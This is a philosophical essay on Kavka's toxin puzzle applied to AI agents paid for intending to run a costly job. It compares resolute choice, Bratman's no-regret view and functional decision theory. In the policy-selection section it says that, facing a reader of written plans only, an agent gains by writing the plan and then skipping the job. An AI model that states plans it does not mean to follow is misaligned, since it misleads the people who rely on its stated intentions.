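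Even a perfect reader of the kind Kavka describes need not register *r*. His scanner detects whether the agent intends at midnight to drink, but *h* and *f* depend on what the agent later does. The scanner would correctly trigger payment for someone who sincerely intended to drink and changed her mind the next morning. If three in ten people who don't drink are like her, the false-pay rate is 0.3, even though the scanner has made no mistakes. Someone who wants to pay only for intentions that will last needs a reader that also predicts reconsideration.

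An AI agent's disposition to reconsider may be somewhere the reader does not look. Suppose the agent's software makes it rewrite its plan whenever a message arrives. The agent will then reconsider whether to run the job when it gets the message confirming that it has received 1,000 credits. This rule may have no effect on the model's activations at step 10, so a scan of them could miss it. Engineers could easily find it by reading the code or by running copies of the agent until after the credits arrive.

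An agent cannot easily set out to exploit a reader that ignores *r*. Suppose the agent works out at step 10 that the reader ignores reconsideration, and concludes that it should run the job only if it fails to change its mind. It now expects to change its mind, so it may be planning to skip the job. A good state reader could detect this plan because it is part of the agent's thinking at the reading time, unlike the disposition the reader missed. The advantage in the right-hand column is therefore safest for agents that have not calculated it, such as an agent that sincerely expects to run the job but whose developers have, perhaps by accident, made it likely to reconsider.

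## Resolute choice: drinking because it was part of the best plan

When the reader of their intentions is reasonably accurate, agents that will drink the toxin do better on average than agents that won't. This advantage doesn't help an agent who already has the money and must decide whether to drink. Defenders of resolute choice think she still has a reason to drink, because drinking belongs to the best plan she could have adopted. If they are right, Kavka's argument fails at step 2, since the agent can foresee at midnight that she will have a good reason to drink in the afternoon, and so she can form the intention.

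### Three ways of choosing over time

In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen compared three ways of handling a plan that looks good now but will look bad later. A myopic planner adopts whichever plan looks best now, without considering what it will prefer later. A sophisticated planner predicts its later preferences and rejects any plan it would abandon. A resolute planner adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it adopted the plan.

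Suppose each of these planners is offered 1,000 credits if, at step 10, it intends to run a useless job at step 50. Running the job costs 100 credits. The myopic planner sees that being paid and running the job is worth 900 credits and turning down the offer is worth nothing, so it plans to run the job. At step 50 it sees only the cost and skips the job. It ends up with 1,000 credits if a state reader accepted its plan as an intention. Levy, restating Kavka's argument in McClennen's terms, says that a person cannot stay myopic at midnight because she cannot help thinking about what she will want the next afternoon. An AI agent that predicted its own behavior badly might stay myopic, but a conduct reader would forecast that the agent would skip the job, so it would pay the agent nothing.

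The sophisticated planner foresees at step 10 that it will want to skip the job, so it never adopts the plan. It could solve the problem by taking the later choice out of its own hands, but Kavka's contract forbids this. The resolute planner adopts the plan, gets the credits and runs the job. With accurate readers, the three end up with:

| Planner | State reader | Conduct reader |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1,000 | 0 |
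| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | 900 | 900 |

Even if the contract allowed the sophisticated planner to bind itself, it would have to pay to do so. Levy reports that this is why David Gauthier preferred resolute planning, which gets the same benefits without that cost. The table compares kinds of planner, but at step 50 the resolute planner could still gain 100 credits by skipping the job. Gauthier tried to show that skipping it would be irrational.

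### Two farmers

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help next week if he expects the farmer to return the help. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, he doesn't care about the neighbour, and once his crops are in he will gain nothing by helping. The neighbour knows all this, so he doesn't help, and they both harvest alone.

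The farmer wants to assure the neighbour that he will return the help. Gauthier supposes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will work. The neighbour is in effect an intention-reader, and his help corresponds to the payment in the toxin puzzle. The farmer cannot sincerely say that he will help if he thinks he will have sufficient reason not to when the time comes. A farmer who judges every act by its future effects therefore loses the neighbour's help, even though he wants his life to go as well as possible.

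Gauthier has the farmer compare whole courses of action. The farmer would do best to sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return the help, receive it, and then not return it, but he cannot plan this, just as Kavka's agent cannot plan to change her mind. He can choose either to give the assurance and return the help or to harvest alone. The first course is better, and Gauthier says the farmer's reason to return the help is that doing so is part of that course.

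An objector could accept that the plan gives the farmer a reason to honour his assurance and still think he has a stronger reason to leave for Florida. Gauthier answers that the farmer would know this in advance and so could not give the assurance. The objector might suggest that the plan weighs more when the farmer gives the assurance, and the burden of honouring it weighs more when the time comes. This fails for the same reason, because the farmer would foresee the change.

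### Judging the way of deliberating

Finally, the objector suggests that the farmer should make himself irrational. If he could convince himself, falsely, that returning the help was rational, he could sincerely promise it. Gauthier suggests that Derek Parfit might hold this view, which resembles Kavka's idea that a good agent might have a duty to corrupt herself. The view relies on a comparison with belief. A belief can be useful but false, and likewise a disposition to return help could be useful even though returning it was irrational.

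Gauthier rejects the comparison. Beliefs are judged by whether they are true, however people arrive at them, but he sees no reason to think that single acts have to meet a similar standard of making things go best from that moment on. The farmer's only standard is his aim that his life go well, and his way of deliberating as a whole serves this aim. It leads him to some acts and also makes acts possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. A way of deliberating that honours assurances gets him the neighbour's help, so it is the rational way to deliberate, and the acts it selects are rational too.

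The rest of his argument depends on this premise. He concedes that the objector's position is formally consistent, but complains that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating. He thinks we should prefer a theory that avoids this, if there is one.

Gauthier then applies the premise to a version of the toxin offer in which the agent is paid at midnight and due to drink at eight the next morning. Suppose she could have someone tie her to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth that would release the toxin at eight, and the donor would accept this as evidence of her intention. If she had no better option, it would be rational to accept a bad night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Deciding to drink would get her the same money without the bad night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. The objector agrees that deciding to drink would be rational, if she could do it, but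 still thinks that drinking would be irrational. Gauthier replies that he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

The case of the woman on the couch shows that becoming certain to drink is worth it. She makes no choice in the morning, so her case doesn't show that drinking is rational for someone who can still choose. McClennen would call her a sophisticated planner. Gauthier needs his premise about ways of deliberating to argue from her case to the resolute planner's.

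### The test for keeping a plan

Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every commitment. Someone might sincerely promise to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little to either of them, she should break the promise. He first considers a rule that commitments bind only if it was rational to make them, but finds that it would let people break too many. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something she should have known the seller would sell for $50. Her offer was irrational, so under this rule she could take the goods and refuse to pay. If sellers knew that she reasoned this way, they would not deal with her.

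His solution is to compare keeping the commitment with never having made one. The buyer made a poor choice in offering $100, but if the object is worth that much to her, paying leaves her no worse off than if she had made no offer, so she should pay. The woman with the interview would have done better to promise nothing, so her promise was foolish and she need not keep it.

To state the test more generally, Gauthier introduces the idea of intentional compatibility. A later act is compatible with an earlier one if the agent could have done the earlier one while consciously intending the later one. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket to Boston, because people can buy tickets that they don't mean to use. Skipping the job is not compatible with having intended to run it. When an earlier act rules out one of the options in this way, the agent compares two things:

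- how well it expects its life to go if it does the best act that is compatible with its commitment
- how well it would have expected its life to go if it had made no such commitment at all

An agent should keep its commitment if doing so is at least as good as never having made it. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent should do whatever is now best. The life without the commitment is only a benchmark, so it need not be something the agent can still choose.

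For the offer of 1,000 credits, the test gives these results at step 50:

| | Runs the job | Had never planned to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The reader paid** | 900 | 0 | Run it |
| **The reader wrongly refused** | −100 | 0 | Skip it |

An agent that applies the test therefore drops its plan after a wrong refusal. Its expected payoff is *h*(*M* − *c*), compared with *hM* − *c* for an agent that drinks whether or not it is paid. With a hit rate of 0.9, the payoffs are 810 and 800 credits, respectively.

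But an agent that can predict the test's results knows at step 10 that it will skip the job if the reader makes a mistake. So it can intend to run the job if paid, but not to run it regardless. Gauthier describes the same difficulty in a version of the harvest story that involves chance. If the farmer returns his neighbour's help, he has an 80% chance of ending up with 8, on a scale of how well his life goes, and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. That averages 6.4, against 5 without the neighbour's help, so he would do better to give an unconditional assurance. But if he is unlucky, helping will fail the test, so he can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 9 if he never helps, and 0 if he helps and gets nothing back. A conditional assurance is worth only 8 to him on average, so he refuses.

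The contract determines whether an agent that intends to run the job if paid will earn the credits. If a conduct reader tells its copies of the agent that the credits have arrived, they will run the job, and the agent will earn the credits. A state reader that looks for an unconditional intention will not find one, so the agent will not earn them. This problem does not arise with Kavka's infallible scanner, because an agent with the intention is certain to be paid.

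### What Gauthier changed his mind about

In papers from 1984, Gauthier had defended a stricter view that would have solved the farmer's problem. If it was rational for an agent to form an intention given what it knew, and things turned out in a way it had allowed for, then it was also rational to act on the intention, even if the agent would have done better never to form it. On that view, an agent that had allowed for the reader's mistakes would have to run the job even after a wrong refusal.

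Gauthier gave up this view because of threats. In another of his farming stories, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one proposes to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin, which would be worse for her than maintaining it alone. If the threat fails, she has learned that making it did her no good, and carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier came to think that a rational person could not ignore this information. A paid agent has learned nothing comparable, because its plan was meant to earn the payment and has done so.

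Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, illustrates the older view with two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The victim's only protection is to become someone who ignores threats, so he does, and he could reasonably expect this to be best for him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomb's owner threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the victim to ignore the threat and die. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, this would not be rational, at least if dying is worse than living as a slave.

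According to MacIntosh (2022), on both the older and newer theories an act that doesn't serve the agent's aim can be rational if forming the intention to do it leads other people to serve that aim. The theories differ over cases where other people don't respond as the agent hoped.

Gauthier recovered part of his position by considering policies, which are general commitments that cover many occasions. For example, a firm might lose money by retaliating against a particular rival's price cut but still be better off than if it had no policy of retaliating. Suppose an AI agent expects 20 offers of 1,000 credits from a reader with a hit rate of 0.9, and adopts a policy of running the job every time, paid or not. It can expect 18 payments and 20 jobs, for a total of 16,000 credits. Running the job after a wrong refusal costs it 100 credits, but it still expects to be far better off than without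 the policy. It can therefore form the unconditional intention that it could not form for a single offer. An agent that ran the job only when paid would expect 16,200 credits, so the policy is worth having only if payment requires an unconditional intention.

Even as part of a policy, it isn't rational to carry out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one whose execution would harm the agent more than the policy could ever benefit it. A nation could not rationally answer a nuclear attack with a war that would destroy it, so it could not sincerely threaten to. Gauthier, who had defended nuclear deterrence, acknowledged that he had missed this limit. The limit also weakens his argument against the orthodox view. He had objected that orthodox agents cannot make commitments that would benefit them, but his own agents have the same problem, though less often. He admits that no account of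 reasons can ensure that an agent's life goes best as judged from every moment in it.

### Can a rational plan include an irrational act?

Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course than doing neither, but he denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier judges the course rational because its outcome is better than the alternative's. Levy thinks we should judge the act of drinking in the same way, and its outcome is worse than that of not drinking. The course is then rational even though it includes an irrational act.

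Gauthier could reply that an act is rational because it belongs to a rational course of action. Levy asks why we should believe this. People may well do better in the long run by sticking to good courses of action even if some of the acts involved are irrational. Nor can Gauthier argue that we should believe his claim because believing it benefits us, since that would not make it true. Levy quotes a 1998 paper in which Gauthier himself says that the benefits of believing that one has a reason to drink seem "quite irrelevant" to whether one has it.

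Gauthier's premise about deliberation gives him an answer. If an act is rational whenever a rational way of deliberating selects it, then acts and courses don't need to pass the same kind of test. However, Levy could still ask why the best way of deliberating is the one with the best effects, when one of those effects is that the agent drinks poison for nothing. The two seem to want different things from a theory of rationality, since Levy wants it to identify the act best supported by the agent's reasons at each moment, while Gauthier wants it to be something an agent can follow without having to trick itself. Drinking meets Gauthier's demand, and it is hard to see what further argument would persuade someone who started from Levy's.

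Mele criticised the link that both Gauthier and McClennen draw between the intention and the act. His example of Ted, who will drink any toxin near him whatever he intends, makes it easier to see how an intention could be rational when the act is not. Rudy-Hiller points out that Ted forms his intention rationally, but Mele concludes that it may not be rational for him to carry it out. The case counts less against Gauthier, whose argument is about agents who could have avoided the harm, than against the general principle that rational intentions always lead to rational acts.

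Levy also compares Gauthier's view with rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow the rules with the best overall consequences even when breaking one would do more good. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "rule-worship", and someone who drinks the toxin after being paid might seem to be worshipping her plan. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman tried to defend steadiness without inviting this charge. He argues that a habit of not reopening settled questions can be justified by its consequences, but he restricts the argument to cases where the agent sticks to an intention without deliberating about it. This might excuse an agent that ran the job because the question of whether to run it never came up, but not one that had asked the question and could see the answer.

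### Would the drinker regret it?

*Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1999) begins with two reasons people make plans. They have limited time and attention, so they can't reason from scratch at every moment, and they need to predict their own behaviour to coordinate their activities. An AI agent with a limited budget for computation has similar reasons to plan. Both reasons seem weak in the toxin case, where working out that drinking achieves nothing takes a few seconds and no other activity depends on the agent drinking.

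Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, describes Bratman as dissatisfied with both resolute and sophisticated planners. Resolute planners cannot change their choices when their ranking of the options changes. Sophisticated planners always follow their current ranking, even when it seems they should stick to their plan. Bratman proposed a no-regret condition, which depends on whether the agent would later regret having stuck to its earlier intention.

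Suppose someone decides to stop after one glass of wine at dinner because she wants to work in the evening. At the table she would prefer a second glass, but she will be glad later if she sticks to her plan, so she should. The toxin drinker who sticks to her plan will spend a day in pain and gain nothing she didn't already have. She will wish she had left the vial alone, so she should not drink. Resolute choice advises sticking to the plan in both cases, while Bratman's condition supports doing so only in the first.

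Bratman combines this with his linking principle. According to Rudy-Hiller, this principle allows an agent to respond to the benefits of having an intention only if it expects that acting on the intention will be rational. Someone who foresees at midnight that she would regret drinking doesn't expect it to be rational, so she cannot rationally form the intention. Bratman therefore ends up close to Kavka's conclusion, though he gives plans more authority than Kavka does. Rudy-Hiller thinks Ted's case casts doubt on the linking principle.

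A defender of Gauthier could say that the drinker's regret depends on what she compares her life with. While she is ill, with a million dollars in the bank, she may regret drinking and still be glad that she was the kind of person who would. Under Bratman's condition, she compares her day with the same day without the drink, while under Gauthier's test she compares it with a life in which she never had the plan. By the afternoon, she can only affect whether she drinks, which favours Bratman. But if she had known in advance that she would follow Bratman's condition, she would not have the money.

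### What kind of reason is it?

Gilbert Harman (1998) devoted a chapter, also called *The Toxin Puzzle*, to whether the agent will have any reason to drink. Levy lists him with Gauthier and McClennen among those who think drinking can be rational. Any such reason must come from something that has already happened, since nothing good will come of drinking. Levy's ordinary example of a backward-looking reason is having made a promise.

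Levy rejects the idea that the agent owes it to herself to drink because she promised herself that she would. He argues that a promise made purely to get rich creates no moral duty to oneself, and at most a practical one. That practical duty was meant to serve her own interests, which now favour not drinking. Her earlier self, who wanted the money, has already got it. Gauthier would not defend drinking on these grounds either. In a 1997 paper that Levy quotes, he says that an agent has no interest in concerns she no longer holds.

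Hinchman (2017) explains differently how an intention can make it rational to follow through, even if the agent would drop the plan on reconsidering it. He holds that an agent who commits herself to a course of action expects to be "swept along" by a story about herself in which she is taking part. This could explain a good deal of ordinary persistence. It gives less support to drinking the toxin, and Hinchman doesn't use it to defend drinking. In earlier work quoted by Levy, Hinchman denied that anyone could form the intention to drink without ignorance, manifest irrationality or outside measures.

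Gauthier argues that the agent should drink because drinking completes a commitment that has left her better off than she would have been without it. This reason is simpler than a promise or a story, since it doesn't require her to find anything appealing about drinking or to admire steadfastness for its own sake.

### What resolute choice asks of an AI agent

An AI agent can have Gauthier's reason to run the job only if it adopted the plan itself. Suppose it finds the line "Step 50: run the job" in its plan file. If a scheduling program or another agent wrote the line, the agent that finds it made no commitment, and skipping the job is consistent with everything it has done. If it wrote the line itself but its software has since summarised the first 20 steps, it may be unable to tell that it did. It would need a record showing that it formed the intention, what it expected in return and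 whether the payment arrived, because Gauthier's test depends on all three.

Such a record is also a weakness. Anyone who could write to the file might add a false entry saying that the agent had received 2,000 credits for agreeing to hand over 500 at step 50. An agent that considered only the future effects of its acts would ignore the entry. A resolute agent would have to check it, for example by looking for the payment in its account. It would also have to honour some real but poor bargains. If it had agreed to run a job costing 300 credits when the billionaire would have settled for one costing 100, it would still have to run the expensive job, because the plan would leave it 700 credits better off than having no plan.

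The agent must also treat its earlier commitment as a reason at step 50. Gauthier goes further and says that someone cannot sincerely make a commitment if she intends to consider breaking it later, and to break it if that turns out best. An agent programmed to pick the most valuable next action at every step would be in that position. At step 50 it would compare running the job with skipping it, and if it knew this at step 10, it could not have decided then to run the job. Its developers would have to let it check, before comparing options, whether an existing commitment had already settled what to do.

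Engineers could distinguish a resolute agent from one that merely carries out whatever is in its file by running copies to step 50 and telling some that the reader had paid and others that it had refused:

| Agent | Told that it was paid | Told that it was refused |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best act at each step | Skips the job | Skips the job |
| Carries out every plan in its file | Runs the job | Runs the job |
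| Applies Gauthier's test to this one plan | Runs the job | Skips the job |

An agent with a general policy of running such jobs would also run the job in both cases. To tell it apart from an agent that carries out every plan in its file, the engineers could give each agent a plan that had proved foolish and was not part of any useful policy. Only the second agent should carry out that plan.

The agent can earn the credits even if Gauthier is wrong and Levy is right that running the job would be irrational. If Gauthier's argument convinces the agent, it sees a reason to run the job and expects to run it, so neither the reason constraint nor the belief constraint prevents it from forming the intention. But the argument has to convince it on the merits. An agent that thinks Levy has the better case at step 9 cannot switch to Gauthier's view at step 10 in order to earn the 1,000 credits.

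Resolute choice also gives an agent that never made a plan no reason to run the job. A conduct reader might examine an agent at step 10 while it was busy with other work, forecast that it would run the job, and pay it without telling it about the offer. If the agent learned only at step 50 why it had been paid, it would have no earlier commitment to complete, so Gauthier's test would permit it to skip the job. Any reason to run it would have to come from the forecast.

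## Policy selection: drinking because the reader's verdict depends on it

A conduct reader may pay an agent that never planned to run the useless job. But if the agent had been going to skip the job, an accurate reader would have kept the 1,000 credits. Defenders of policy selection think this gives the agent a reason to run the job. They hold that an agent should choose whichever rule for what to do in each situation gives the best results, counting the rule's effect on anyone who predicts or inspects it.

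### One procedure in several places

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) developed this idea into a formal theory. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function of the agent's beliefs, goals and observations. An agent using causal decision theory asks what its act will bring about, whereas one using functional decision theory asks what follows if its decision procedure gives a certain output, both in its own case and in any copy or model of the procedure.

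They illustrate this with a woman and her psychological twin, who choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The woman knows that her twin reasons exactly as she does. She can't affect her twin's choice, so under causal decision theory she should defect. Her twin reaches the same conclusion, and each leaves with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, she treats the two choices as one output of the same procedure, so she compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates.

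This doesn't require her to influence her twin. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, because they calculate the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence. A predictor who builds a good model of an agent is linked to it in the same way, whether the model is a simulation or a page of notes. Errors in the model weaken the link but don't remove it.

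Under functional decision theory, the gap between a reader's hit rate and its false-pay rate matters only to the extent that it comes from the reader tracking the decision itself. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers die more often there, but the lesion doesn't model anyone's decision, so an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke. Similarly, suppose a reader pays every agent in a certain data centre because agents there happen to run more of their scheduled jobs. Its records might show a large gap, but an agent there that skipped the job would still get the credits.

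Functional and evidential decision theory both recommend taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) say that functional decision theory nevertheless has nearly the same structure as causal decision theory. The difference is that a functional agent counts whatever depends on its decision procedure as under its influence.

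### Parfit's hitchhiker

The paper's closest worked case to the toxin puzzle comes from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. As in Kavka's offer, the benefit comes first, and by the time the agent has to pay, paying gains her nothing.

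Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should keep her $1,000 once she is in the city. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly say that she will pay, so the driver leaves her there. Under functional decision theory, she compares the expected losses if her decision procedure outputs "pay" and if it outputs "don't pay". Suppose the driver is right 99 times in 100 about both kinds of agent, and death counts as a $1,000,000 loss. An agent that would pay has an expected loss of $10,990, from a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of death. An agent that wouldn't pay has an expected loss of $990,000, so she should pay.

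Yudkowsky and Soares compare Parfit's hitchhiker to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave behind the $1,000 in the first. The two problems have the same structure, but many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one reason is moral, since an agent who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. The billionaire in the toxin puzzle doesn't care whether anyone drinks, so someone who would pay the driver only out of gratitude has no similar reason to drink.

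Yudkowsky and Soares's other arguments don't rely on gratitude. An agent who knew in advance that she would face the transparent boxes would bind herself to take only one if she could, and they think it is then rational to act as though she had. They also argue that new information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. An agent that follows evidential decision theory violates this principle in Kavka's offer. Suppose a conduct reader has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-pay rate of 0.05. If the agent didn't know whether the credits had arrived, it would run the job and expect 800 credits. If it knew they had arrived, it would skip the job, and because the reader would usually foresee this, its expected payoff would be only 50. At step 10, it should therefore be willing to pay up to 750 credits to avoid receiving the message about its payment.

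### The agent that already has the credits

At step 50, the agent can see 1,000 credits in its account, so it is hard to see how its choice could still matter to the payment. The answer depends on where the observation enters the calculation. Let V be how well things go for the agent, let x be what it has observed, and let "do" mean setting something to a value and recalculating whatever depends on it. In simplified form, the agent chooses the act *a* that maximises:

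- **causal decision theory:** the expected value of V given do(act = *a*) and observation = *x*
- **functional decision theory:** the expected value of V given do(output of my procedure on input *x* = *a*)

Under the causal formula, the agent assumes that it has received the credits, then compares its acts. Under the functional formula, the agent uses the observation to identify which output it is choosing, namely what its procedure does after a message that the credits have arrived. It doesn't assume that the message will arrive whatever that output is.

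Yudkowsky and Soares work through this for an agent named Fiona who sees both transparent boxes full. Their expression for her case still lists the full box as an observation, but their calculation includes the chance that the box is empty. If Fiona would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, then taking only the second when both are full is worth $990,010, and taking both is worth $11,000. She imagines that if her procedure told her to take both, the second box would probably have been empty.

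An agent at step 50 can reason in the same way. The reader probably forecast how the agent's procedure responds when the credits arrive, so it probably paid if the procedure runs the job and probably refused if the procedure skips it. With the hit rate and false-pay rate above, running the job is worth 810 credits and skipping it is worth 50.

Other versions of policy selection differ in what the agent holds fixed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's definition of the updateless theory, under which an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. In a case from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020),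 a predictor tosses a coin that lands tails and asks the agent for $1. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10, but only if the agent's source code showed that it would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4.50 on average, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that treats tails as a settled fact refuses. The formula in *Functional Decision Theory* can give either result, depending on whether the toss is part of the agent's picture of the world or an observation it responds to.

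Versions also differ in whether the agent chooses one output at a time or a whole policy. Suppose a perfectly accurate reader pays only agents that would run the job both after being paid and after being refused. Running it in both situations is worth 900 credits. An agent that considers each situation separately, and expects to skip the job in the other, sees no gain from running it in either and may never run it. An agent that compares whole policies would choose to run it in both and gain the 900 credits. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version that chooses policies, but say that as far as they can tell it makes a difference only when several agents interact. This case seems to be a counterexample, unless the reader counts as an agent.

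### What each reader's verdict depends on

With a conduct reader, the verdict depends on the procedure that will make the later choice. For this offer, the agent should therefore run the job if the reader's hit rate exceeds its false-pay rate by at least roughly 0.1. A similar threshold appears in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a blackmailer who threatens to publish information that would cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer targets only people she expects to pay. If she wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs an average of $900, so Fiona, the victim, refuses even after receiving the letter. Fiona would pay if the rate were above 0.1%.

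The engineers have to specify what the conduct reader forecasts. Suppose an agent skips the job if the reader pays and runs it if the reader refuses. A simple forecast of whether the job will run then always turns out to be wrong. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) avoids this circularity by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule rather than its actual decision. Here, the reader would forecast what the agent does when told that the credits have arrived, which is well defined whether or not the reader pays.

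If the conduct reader works by running copies, even an agent that follows causal decision theory may have a reason to run the job. At step 50, it might be one of the reader's copies, with a simulated balance of 1,000 credits. If it is a copy, running the job causes the real agent to be paid and costs nothing real. Suppose the agent cares about the real account and assigns probability *p* to being the reader's only copy. It should run the job if 1,000*p* > 100(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* > 1/11. The argument fails if the agent can tell that it isn't in a simulation, and it doesn't apply to a reader that works out the forecast from the code.

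With a text reader, the agent should write the plan and then skip the job, because it can write the same words whatever it does later. This changes if the reader sees reasoning that the agent can't help writing truthfully. An agent whose procedure was going to output "skip" would then probably reveal this in its reasoning, so the verdict would depend on the later choice.

A state reader is harder to analyse because it examines the agent at step 10 and doesn't make a forecast. Its verdict can still depend on the later choice through the agent's own expectations. If an agent knows itself well and its procedure will skip the job at step 50, then at step 10 it expects to skip the job. Under the belief constraint, it therefore lacks the intention to do the job, and an accurate state reader won't pay it.

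Parfit's driver is a state reader too, since she detects whether the agent is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares later describe her as predicting whether the agent will pay. The two descriptions are interchangeable only because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agents are smart enough to know what they would do in the city.

How strongly the verdict depends on the later choice can be calculated. Let *a* be the chance that an agent that will run the job expects to, and *b* the chance that an agent that will skip it wrongly expects to run it. Suppose that agents form the intention exactly when they expect to run the job. The reader finds an intention with probability *d* when there is one and with probability *e* when there isn't, whatever the agent later does. The gap between the hit rate and the false-pay rate is then

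(*a* − *b*) × (*d* − *e*).

The left-hand factor measures the agent's self-knowledge, and the right-hand factor measures the reader's accuracy. If *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.15, *d* is 0.95 and *e* is 0.05, the gap is 0.72, and the agent should run the job. Suppose instead that the agent merely assumes AI assistants usually carry out their plans, so *b* is 0.90. The gap drops to 0.045, which is too small to justify running the job, even though the reader is as accurate as before.

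But an agent that uses this result to decide to skip the job will no longer wrongly expect to run it, so the reader's verdict will again depend on what the agent will do. The advice to skip the job is therefore stable only for agents that haven't worked it out by step 10. An agent that has thought the offer through has the most reason to run the job.

This argument fails if the belief constraint is false. If an agent can intend to run the job while knowing that it will skip it, policy selection recommends forming the intention, collecting the credits and skipping the job. If the reason constraint is true, the agent must also see a reason to run the job. An agent that accepts policy selection sees one, because it thinks it would probably have no credits if its procedure told it to skip the job. It therefore satisfies both constraints, as does an agent that accepts Gauthier's argument. Kavka's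 agent would reject this reason because she considers only what drinking would cause.

### Is the offer fair?

Someone can always design a problem that rewards a bad theory. For example, a predictor could give money to people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that functional decision theory seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because how or why someone takes one box makes no difference to the predictor.

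By this standard, an offer with a conduct reader is fair, and so is one with a text reader, since writing a plan is something the agent does. With a state reader, the payoff also depends on how and why the agent acts. Suppose two agents both run the job at step 50. One decided at step 10 to run it, while the other has no plans and runs whatever job its schedule shows. They behave identically, but only the first gets the credits, because it had the intention. Kavka's offer therefore doesn't meet the definition, and the claim about fair problems doesn't automatically apply to it.

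Unlike the alphabetical problem, however, the offer doesn't reward or punish agents for following a particular theory. Among agents that know themselves well and form intentions whenever they expect to act, the state reader's payments closely follow later conduct, so the offer is close to fair for them. An agent that knows itself badly can do better by sincerely expecting to run the job and then skipping it, but only because of a false belief, which the definition also excludes.

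Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. They imagine a game in which someone punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona. Fiona always loses this game, although the punishment depends only on behaviour. They would like to replace it with an equivalent game for each rival theory, but have no general way of finding one.

### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. He argues against the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main example is a person who has committed an indiscretion and can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz calls this recommendation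 "insane", because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. Similarly, Kavka's agent already has the million when she decides, so she has the money whether or not she drinks.

One commenter objected that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, Schwarz's situation is impossible, since nobody who would refuse ever receives the threat. Schwarz answered that he meant an extremely reliable blackmailer who can still be wrong. In *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn accepts that the blackmailer can be wrong and compares the risks. If the blackmailer errs once in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros), someone who would pay almost certainly loses $1, while someone who would refuse has a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000. In *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn adds that the decision procedure decides more than once, because it also runs in the predictor's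 head.

These replies show that being someone who refuses is beneficial, which Schwarz largely accepts. He agrees that, on average, purely selfish people often do better if they follow functional decision theory, but he thinks the right test is how well the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the problems came about. By that test, someone who has received the threat does better by paying, and someone looking at two full boxes does better by taking both. He concedes that he can't prove his test is better. This is close to the disagreement between Levy and Gauthier over resolute choice, and new examples are unlikely to settle it, because each side counts success differently.

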